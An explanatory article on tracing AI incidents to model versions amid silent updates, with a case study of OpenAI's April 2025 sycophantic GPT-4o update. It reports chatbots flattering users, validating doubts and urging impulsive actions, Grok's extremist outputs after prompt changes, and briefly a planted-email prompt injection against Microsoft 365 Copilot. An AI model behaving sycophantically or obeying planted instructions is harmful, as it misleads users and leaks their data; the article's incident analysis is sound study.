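# Attributing AI incidents to model versions when products change without notice

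## What does it mean to attribute an AI incident to a model version?

Attributing an AI incident to a model version means establishing which version of the model was running when a harm or near harm took place. This is often difficult for consumer chatbots because companies replace the model behind a product many times without renaming the product, and reports of harm often give only the product's name.

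*Incident 1370* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, is an ordinary example. It concerns a 19-year-old Californian who died of an overdose. His mother told the news site SFGATE that his ChatGPT logs showed requests for guidance on drug use over about 18 months, and she alleges that the chatbot sometimes gave detailed instructions after first refusing. The record lists one incident date, 31 May 2025, and one implicated system, ChatGPT.

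Those 18 months began in late 2023, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its running list of changes to the models in ChatGPT, go back only to July 2024. Between August 2024 and May 2025, they include at least eight entries describing changes to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT at the time, or to its instructions. "ChatGPT" in this record therefore refers to a succession of systems, and nothing in the record shows which of them produced a particular reply.

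### What counts as an incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Near harm means that something outside the system stopped the damage, as when a customer fooled by a cloned voice orders a transfer and a bank employee halts it. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count as an incident if nobody acts on it.

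The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs its own incident monitor, defines an incident more strictly. Its definition, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes in full, requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. If harm is only plausible, the OECD calls it a hazard. The database's wider definition is more practical for studying versions, because much of the public record consists of allegations that no court or regulator has tested. Under that definition, an AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harm or near harm.

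### From the product to the configuration

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output comes close to what its developers want. The weights then normally stay fixed until the provider replaces them with another set. Two sets can appear under the same name in the menu and still produce different answers to the same question. The terms below range from the name a user sees to everything that shaped a single reply.

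| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | The brand under which users meet a system | ChatGPT |
| Model name | The name a provider gives to a model, often kept through several versions | GPT-4o |
| Model version | One fixed set of trained weights, told apart from earlier and later sets sold under the same model name | The GPT-4o weights serving ChatGPT on a given day |
| Snapshot | A model version with its own dated identifier, which a developer can request | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 |
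| Alias | An identifier that the provider can point to a newer snapshot without changing the name | gpt-4o |
| System prompt | Instructions that the provider places before every conversation and that users normally do not see | ChatGPT's instructions on when to call its image generator |
| Configuration | Everything that produced a given reply: model version, system prompt, settings, memory, tools, routing and serving software | All of these together, for one message at one moment |

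A developer and a ChatGPT user might both say that they use GPT-4o. The developer reaches the model through an API, which lets other software send it requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page for developers lists three snapshots under that name, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. The undated identifier "gpt-4o" is an alias for the August snapshot, so a developer who requests it does not get the newest one.

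The ChatGPT user may well get something else. OpenAI's model list describes a separate identifier, chatgpt-4o-latest, which points to whichever GPT-4o snapshot ChatGPT is using at the time. OpenAI lists no dated snapshots under that identifier. When the company improved GPT-4o in March 2025, it released the improved model as the newest snapshot of chatgpt-4o-latest and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model in the coming weeks. Yet the developer page lists no GPT-4o snapshot dated later than November 2024. Some versions of GPT-4o that served millions of conversations therefore appear never to have had a dated identifier, and the best label for them is the period when they ran.

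The history of an alias is also hard to recover. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asks when gpt-4o began to point to the August snapshot. A listing in the thread shows which snapshot each alias points to now, but not when that changed. Not every model has dated snapshot names, either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the default snapshot of the company's flagship model under the same undated identifier as the model itself.

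Knowing a model's exact weights is not enough to determine what a user received. Ezell and colleagues point out that a system prompt applies by default in the developer's own interface but may be absent when other software calls the model through the API, so the same snapshot can behave differently. System prompts also change. On 12 May 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's to make the model call the image generator when users wanted a picture. Since GPT-5, ChatGPT has also used a router, software that decides which model answers each message. In October 2025, OpenAI said its router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so replies in one conversation could come from different models. The configuration can also change without a new model version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers, the company made GPT-5.2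 about 40% faster in February 2026 by altering its serving software, without changing the weights.

At minimum, attributing an incident to a model version means establishing which version was running when the incident happened. A fuller attribution also establishes the configuration. A record that gives only a model name does not meet the minimum. For instance, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1609* attributes allegedly harmful medical advice in June and July 2025 to "ChatGPT-4o" but does not specify the version.

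### How much notice users get

If providers announced and dated every change, an investigator could look up which version was running on the day of an incident. But the amount of notice varies considerably, and OpenAI's records contain examples of four levels.

Companies announce and describe some changes. On 29 January 2025 OpenAI told ChatGPT users that GPT-4o's training data now ran to June 2024 instead of November 2023, that the model had become better at reading images and at mathematics and science, and that it would use more emoji. Someone comparing conversations from before and after that date would know roughly which differences to look for.

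Other announcements barely describe the change. OpenAI's entry of 5 November 2024 for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, is a single sentence announcing an update for users on certain plans. For the GPT-4o update of 12 August 2024, the company wrote "Bug fixes and performance improvements", then explained that it would have liked to tell users exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was an unsolved research problem. A vague announcement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a provider is withholding information, since it may be unable to describe the change in useful detail. The developer changelog is equally vague about chat-latest, an alias that follows the model in ChatGPT. Its five entries for that alias between 5 May and 7 October 2026 are worded almost identically, and none describes a change in the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's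 *Chat Latest* page, the snapshot underneath "will be regularly updated".

Providers also make some changes deliberately without announcing them at the time. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem in its Standard and Light settings. The release notes have no entry for that day, and OpenAI disclosed the change in them on 4 February, 25 days later. An earlier case came to light through a rollback, the return of a product to an earlier version after a faulty update. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was withdrawing a snapshot of its o4-mini model, deployed less than a week before, because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content. The notes have no entry for the deployment itself, so their readers first learned of the snapshot from the notice of its withdrawal. Both changes were disclosed afterwards, and it is not known how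 many others never were.

Finally, a provider may change a product by accident, and it cannot announce the change until it notices it. The January 2026 adjustment also mistakenly lowered the Extended setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a fault in how they encoded images and advised developers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

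"Silent" is therefore a matter of degree. A silent update is a change that the company doesn't tell users about, or describes too vaguely for them to identify. An update can also be silent for some users and not others, because a note in a developer changelog may never reach the people who use the consumer product. Even when a company describes an update, users may not learn what matters about it. For example, OpenAI announced the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 as including "subtle changes to the way it responds", and reverted it within days because it was overly agreeable.

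### Version, cause and responsibility

An AI incident raises three separate questions: which model version was running, whether that version caused the harm, and who is responsible. People discussing AI harm often conflate these questions, but answering one does not answer the others.

Which version was running during an incident is a factual question, and it has an answer even if nobody outside the company can find it. Identifying the version does not blame it for the incident, just as identifying the make of a car in a collision does not blame the make for the crash.

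To decide whether an AI system is implicated in a harm, Atherton and McGregor suggest asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action or output. Attributing the harm to a particular version also requires comparing that version's replies with those another version would have given the same person in the same conversation. If the older and newer versions would both have given the dangerous answer, the system is implicated but the update is not.

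The framework of Ezell and colleagues shows how much of the cause can lie elsewhere. Their subject is AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a web browser, and they sort the causes of incidents into three groups:

- system factors, which include training data, training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools);
- contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious instructions in it;
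- cognitive errors, meaning failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Only the training factors determine a given version's weights. Suppose a malicious web page gets an agent to send private data to a stranger. An investigator who knows the exact version might still find that the useful explanation lies in the page, or in scaffolding that failed to screen it. Ezell and colleagues also note that the cause of the problem with the April 2025 update was not obvious even to OpenAI, although the company knew which update had gone wrong.

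Responsibility is a legal and moral matter. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026), the parents of the young man in Incident 1370 have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. The version's identity could become evidence in such a case, for example about what testing the company had done before release, but it would not decide the case. Atherton and McGregor caution editors that "implicated" does not mean solely responsible, and that responsibility may be spread across developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users.

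Attributing an incident to a model version establishes only what was running at the time. It is valuable because other people, including the statisticians who count incidents, can use that information.

### Why anyone asks

The most immediate reason to attribute an incident to a model version is to fix the fault. Engineers try to reproduce the fault, and testing this month's model may reveal little about a failure in last month's, so they need as much of the original configuration as they can get. Ezell and colleagues cite aviation and healthcare as examples to follow, because formal reporting systems in those fields collect detailed data on accidents and near misses so that investigators can find root causes and prevent a repetition. They argue that public AI incident databases are less useful for this work because reporting is voluntary and usually leaves out sensitive material such as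 an agent's written reasoning.

Courts, regulators and injured people may want to know which model version was involved in an incident so they can find out whether the company had warning of a problem before the harm, and whether it had already replaced that version. The sequence of versions and dates can matter as much to them as the technical detail of any one reply.

Researchers assign incidents to model versions to learn whether failures become more or less common as models become more capable. They divide the number of incidents for each version by its exposure, the amount of use it received, measured in conversations or users. They can then compare the resulting rates with a capability score that summarises a model's performance on many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Some errors in individual cases are acceptable, provided that they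 do not all bias the result in the same direction. The product name "ChatGPT" is not enough for this comparison, because it has covered models of very different capability and has no single score.

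## Which parts of an AI product can change while its name stays the same?

Almost every part of an AI product can change while its name stays the same, including the model. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began introducing "GPT-6" in ChatGPT's chat tab. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users get a model called GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users, whose rollout began a day later, get GPT-6 Luna. The Pro reasoning option runs on a third model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI charges developers 20 times as much to process text with Sol as with Luna, so the two are unlikely to be equally capable. A report of harm that names "GPT-6 in ChatGPT" could refer to any of the three models.

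The provider can also change the instructions, settings and software around a model, and a company that resells the model can make changes of its own. These changes happen on separate schedules, so the date of an incident may be enough to identify one part of the configuration but not the others.

### Weights and aliases

A provider replaces a model version by training new weights and loading them onto its servers under the old name. The new weights often differ only modestly from the previous ones. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that the update was not a new frontier-class model and that its team was constantly adding good data, removing bad data and trying new research methods.

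Even a modest change can have effects the provider didn't intend. OpenAI meant the o4-mini snapshot it withdrew in June 2025 to improve the length of the model's replies, but flagged content rose. The withdrawal notice doesn't include the subject of that content or the size of the rise, so it is weak evidence of harm. It does imply that the snapshot reached users no earlier than 31 May, so someone investigating a reply from o4-mini in the first days of June would have to consider two versions.

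With an alias, the name can move to a new version while the old one stays available. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI pointed five aliases to newer snapshots. The alias gpt-realtime-mini, for a model used in spoken conversation, moved from a snapshot dated 6 October 2025 to one dated 15 December. Developers who used the alias got the December snapshot without changing their own software, but they could still request the October one by its dated name.

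OpenAI had released the December snapshot on 15 December, 29 days before it moved the alias. The date in a snapshot's name is therefore a poor guide to when people began to receive it through an alias. An investigator needs the date of the move, which the changelog does not always include. For example, it has no entry for the gpt-4o alias's move to the August 2024 snapshot.

### System prompts

A system prompt is ordinary text, so a provider can rewrite it without training anything. The edit can be very narrow. Ezell and colleagues cite a sentence that Anthropic added to the prompt of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in September 2024. It instructed the model never to call news from after its training period unverified or rumoured, and simply to tell users when its training data ended.

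The best-known failures of this kind involve Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and a violation of its internal policies.

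xAI did not disclose who had made the change, but it acknowledged that the person had bypassed its review process for prompts, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reported. The company then began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every edit. This was the second such episode in four months. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

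The layer that failed in July 2025 is harder to identify. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the statement that followed, which attributed the posts to an update in code upstream of the bot. The statement said the update was active for 16 hours, made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including those with extremist views, and was "independent of the underlying language model". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) puts the start at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which would mean the update stopped running at about 3 p.m. the next day.

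Other accounts point to other layers. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, citing xAI, attributed the behavior to an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) likewise reported that xAI removed a directive on the day of the posts. Musk at least partly blamed the weights, writing on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's problems by changing the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

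These accounts are probably compatible. Outdated code could have inserted the outdated instruction into the prompt, and a model with different training might have received the same instruction without praising Hitler. If the 16-hour window is right, it is good evidence that the code triggered the episode, because the posts began and ended within that window. But it doesn't rule out a role for the weights, and the window is xAI's own claim.

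The July case also shows how easily someone could blame the wrong update. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly" and that users would notice a difference. An observer relying only on public announcements would have suspected that change, but according to xAI the faulty code went live three days later. The prompts on GitHub might not have helped either, since code that adds text to the model's input can change while the published prompt stays the same.

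Most prompt changes are much milder. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational. On 10 February, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant again to make its tone more measured. The same day, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-5.2-chat-latest to the model then in ChatGPT, which suggests that the second change involved new weights. A user might have noticed the chatbot becoming chattier and then calmer within three weeks, but could not have told from the replies that the first change came from the prompt and the second probably from the weights.

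### Settings

A setting controls how much thinking a reasoning model does before it answers. More thinking usually improves the answer but costs more and takes longer, so providers keep adjusting the setting.

In January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut to the Standard setting on 3 February. It also cut the Extended setting by accident, and until it corrected this on 4 February, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking than before under the same label. OpenAI says it adjusts these defaults periodically and that thinking time is not directly comparable between models. A record that someone used "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended" is therefore incomplete without a date.

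A model may also run with a different setting from the one a developer requested. On 9 January 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in its image model gpt-image-1.5 that had caused it to edit images at high fidelity even when developers asked for low. A developer's log of those requests would have shown low fidelity, although the model used high.

### Routing and fallback

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 as a single system that switched automatically between models. Users can let ChatGPT choose the model, and those who pick one themselves may still get replies from another.

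ChatGPT's router had been sending conversations with people in acute distress to reasoning models. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began to roll out a version of GPT-5 Instant that it had trained to recognise distress better, and announced that it would now send these conversations to that model instead. This applied to users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or any non-reasoning model, including GPT-4o, which stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore have received some replies from GPT-5 Instant.

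Conversations about a mental health crisis are among the most likely to end up in a report of harm, and they are also where the model selected in the menu is the least reliable guide to which model answered. OpenAI says that ChatGPT tells users which model is active when they ask. But a person in crisis has little reason to ask, and relatives who read the conversation months later cannot ask the system that was running then.

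Usage limits also cause switches between models. In May 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini as the fallback for free users who had used up their GPT-4o allowance. In March 2026 it made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so they could receive replies from a model that does not appear in ChatGPT's model menu. Because heavy users reach their limits most often, very long conversations are more likely than short ones to contain replies from a smaller model.

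A conversation can also continue after its model is retired. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro, depending on which form of GPT-5.1 they had used. A transcript that begins in January and ends in April may therefore contain replies from two model generations. An investigator who reopens an old conversation and sends a new message will test the replacement, even though the retired model's replies still appear above the new message.

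Finally, users with the same plan and default preset can get different models on the same day. When OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to ChatGPT's Work tab on 26 October 2026, it warned that a default preset might give some Plus and Pro users Terra at medium effort and others GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

### Serving software

A model needs serving software to run it. This software spreads the model's weights over many chips, calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and selects a token. A fault at any of these steps can spoil a reply even if the weights are unchanged since training.

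Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such faults in unusual detail. The first began on 5 August 2025, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem much worse, and at the peak, during one hour on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server.

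These figures all describe one bug, which can look minor or serious depending on whether one counts requests or people, and over what period. Researchers make the same choices whenever they calculate a failure rate for a model version.

The other two bugs appeared in late August and affected how tokens were selected. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the reply, so a few people who asked a question in English saw Thai characters in the answer. The other came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround had hidden this bug since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

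The third bug would have made bad replies hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the outcome could depend on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. The company couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. An investigator who reruns a harmful conversation and gets a harmless answer therefore can't rule out this kind of fault.

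Anthropic itself took weeks to find the causes, even with full access to its systems. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic distribution.

The first public notice was also less accurate than the later account. Anthropic initially reported that the misrouting had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and had ended on 4 September, as Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) recorded on 9 September. According to the postmortem, the company began deploying the fix on 4 September and had finished on its own platform by 16 September. On 12 September, Anthropic also added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models in *Model output quality* (2025), the incident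 page on its status site. Anyone who relied on the first notice could have dated the end of the misrouting almost two weeks too early and wrongly ruled out Opus 3.

### Memory and tools

A language model does not remember a conversation between messages. Each time the user writes, the product sends the model the earlier messages again, often with notes saved from previous chats and results from tools such as web search. A change in what the product sends can look to the user like a change in the model.

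A change to how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning caused some of the complaints that reached Anthropic in March and April 2026. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 26 March the company introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working without a record of why it had acted as it did, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

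The other two causes came from layers already described:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. It explained the change in a message inside the product, and most users kept the new default. After complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final replies to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

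Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Its API was unaffected. On 1 April, a Claude Code user working with Opus 4.6 could have encountered two of the three problems at once, while a developer using Opus 4.6 directly through the API would have encountered neither. If both had filed reports naming the model, the reports would have seemed to contradict each other.

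A product's tools can change too. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for editing text and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking, and on the same day it changed the writing style of GPT-5.5 Instant. In October OpenAI gave GPT-6 Pro the ability to run several agents in parallel on parts of a task, without renaming it. Behaviour can change even when nobody updates anything. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that looks up a person's order history before giving advice. If too many requests reach the order system at once, the lookup fails and the agent gives generic advice instead.

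### Resold models

The company whose name is on a product often did not train the model inside it. Both companies then make decisions about versions, and sometimes each runs its own servers.

A seller can change the model behind its product without any action by its customers. Synthflow, which offers OpenAI models within its own product, announced in *GPT-5-chat deprecation* that it would move every customer still using gpt-5-chat to gpt-5.2 on 20 March. Synthflow's customers could read the notice, but a member of the public dealing with a service built by one of those customers would have had no particular reason to look for it.

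The servers that run a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Amazon and Google both offer Claude through their own cloud services, alongside Anthropic's. In August 2025, a bug misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's service in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service, and fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's were affected. An incident report that names Sonnet 4 but not the company that served it omits the best clue to whether this bug could have been involved.

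Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub use the name Copilot for separate assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot for office work and GitHub Copilot for programming. In one case that Ezell and colleagues cite, security testers planted malicious instructions in an email and used them to extract private information through Microsoft 365 Copilot. That finding doesn't necessarily apply to GitHub Copilot, which does a different job with access to different data. If a report mentions only "Copilot", an investigator has to establish which assistant was involved, then which company's model was answering and who had chosen that model.

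### Who can see a change

The provider can in principle see a change in any layer it runs, although Anthropic's two accounts show that it may take weeks to notice one. Other people's ability to see changes varies more. The table summarises the cases above. Most of them involve three companies, so other providers may disclose more or less.

| Layer | Who can see a change, apart from the provider | Public trace |
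|---|---|---|
| Weights | Users, if the provider announces the new version | Often a dated note; for the o4-mini snapshot, only the notice of its withdrawal |
| Alias | Developers who follow the changelog | A dated entry for gpt-realtime-mini, but none for gpt-4o's move to the August 2024 snapshot |
| System prompt | Anyone, if the company publishes its prompts | xAI's prompts on GitHub since May 2025; a short description of OpenAI's January 2026 change |
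| Settings | Users can see the label, but not how much thinking it stands for | OpenAI's note 25 days after the first change; Anthropic's message inside Claude Code |
| Routing and fallback | Users who ask ChatGPT which model is active | General rules in release notes, without a public record for individual messages |
| Serving software | Usually nobody, though users may notice worse replies | Anthropic's status notices and postmortem, weeks after the first bug began |
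| Memory and tools | Users, when a tool appears or disappears; faults in memory are harder to recognise | Release notes for new tools; Anthropic's explanation after it had fixed the memory bug |
| Resold model | The reseller's customers, but not necessarily the people they serve | The reseller's own notices, if it publishes any |

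## What happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and the next day it began returning users to an earlier version. ChatGPT therefore ran at least three configurations under the name "GPT-4o" in less than a week.

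AI researchers call this kind of behaviour sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the post-mortem OpenAI published on 2 May, reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In a Reddit exchange that Willison (2025) reproduced, it called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "absolutely brilliant". GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

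### GPT-4o's update history

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI's model release notes for the following year have six entries announcing an updated version, not counting entries for new features such as canvas.

| Date of entry | What OpenAI told users |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | Users tended to prefer the new version; no specific differences |
| 3 September 2024 | Better at using uploaded files and at saving key parts of a conversation to memory |
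| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing and better work with uploaded files, for paying users |
| 29 January 2025 | More recent training data; better at images, mathematics, science and coding; more emoji |
| 27 March 2025 | Better at following instructions and at coding; a better sense of what users mean; fewer emoji |
| 25 April 2025 | Changes to when it saves memories; better at technical and scientific problems; a more proactive manner |

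In the August entry, OpenAI's only claim about the new version's behaviour was that it was one "ChatGPT users tend to prefer". The same day, OpenAI's ChatGPT account posted on X that the model had been live "since last week" (Digital Trends, 2024). The date of an entry is therefore not always the date the version went live.

OpenAI gave a different count in its post-mortem, writing that it had released "five major updates" to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the launch, focused on personality and helpfulness. It did not list the five. It may have considered one of the six too minor to include, or it may have left out the update it had just withdrawn. OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT include only the March and April 2025 updates, so an investigator who used that list alone would miss four version changes.

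### From the A/B test to the rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that OpenAI prepared many candidate versions for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then gave these to some users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups respond to different versions. Users preferred the replies of a candidate that staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

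OpenAI began releasing HH to everyone on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when Sam Altman posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". By Saturday he had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was much faster than replacing the weights. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. According to The Decoder, Altman wrote on 29 April that the rollback had finished overnight for free users and would finish later that day for paying users.

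OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier, more balanced version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as the late-March version, which staff called GG, and report that it was also sycophantic. Altman's complaint that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic supports their account. The rollback therefore reduced the sycophancy without eliminating it. OpenAI did not go back further because that would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

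OpenAI's notes list no later update to GPT-4o's weights. Unless OpenAI made one without listing it, the March version stayed in ChatGPT until the company retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, although far fewer people probably used it after GPT-5 became the default in August 2025. HH was in general use for less than six days, so anyone who blames it for a harm attributed to "GPT-4o in 2025", including in the lawsuits over the model, needs a date within those days.

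### Which configuration a user could have had

The table lists the possible configurations, reconstructed from OpenAI's post-mortem, Altman's rollback announcement and the account of Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It covers only the weights and the system prompt, so differences in memory and personal settings would multiply the configurations.

| Date (2025) | What a ChatGPT user who chose GPT-4o could have had |
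|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The March version; for a small number of people in the A/B test, HH or another candidate |
| 24 April and part of 25 April | The March version or HH, depending on whether the rollout had reached them |
| End of the rollout on 25 April to late on 27 April | HH with its original system prompt |
| Late on 27 April to the start of the rollback on 28 April | HH with a revised system prompt |
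| During the rollback on 28 and 29 April | HH with a revised system prompt, or the March version; free users got the March version first |
| After the rollback | The March version, with a system prompt that OpenAI has not specified |

On the morning of 29 April, for instance, a free user would have had the March version, while a paying user might still have had HH. A record would have to include the time and the account type to distinguish the two versions.

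If "late Sunday night" refers to the time in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, it was already Monday morning in Europe. A European who used ChatGPT early on 28 April could have had either system prompt. OpenAI also wrote that it had pushed "updates" to the prompt, so there may have been more than one revised version.

Developers' access to HH is less certain. On 25 April, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the update was available in ChatGPT but not yet through the API. The next day, The Decoder wrote that the alias chatgpt-4o-latest continued to point to the newest ChatGPT model, which would have given developers HH as well. Neowin's account is slightly favoured because OpenAI's March entry explicitly included the API and its April entry did not, and The Decoder may have been describing what the alias normally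 did. The dated snapshots did not include HH, because the newest was from November 2024.

### Why the model became sycophantic

The first public explanation was that the system prompt had caused the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, posted that the company had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the fix. Willison (2025) published a comparison, in which an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" was replaced with one to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery.

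OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause, although the comparison had made it look that way. Willison added in an update that other observers had reported that the instruction had been in the prompt for much longer. The leaked prompts were good evidence of what OpenAI had changed on the night of 27 April, but they could not show what it had changed on 24 April, when the behaviour started.

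OpenAI's fuller explanation concerns how it trains updates to GPT-4o. The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, then trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and how much each signal counts affects the model's behaviour.

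The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial in separate tests. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.3, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the honest response scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.42. If it makes up 50%, the flattering response scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.55. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

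OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish experiments that removed one change at a time, the clearest way to separate their effects. It also reported that users' saved memories worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite. They said teams had examined HH and found that its training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation if the March version was already sycophantic, because OpenAI says it introduced the additional signal in April. The April changes more likely amplified an existing tendency, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while."

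### What the tests measured and missed

OpenAI tested HH in several ways before release. Its post-mortem describes the usual checks:

- Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".
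- The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses, and patterns of use.

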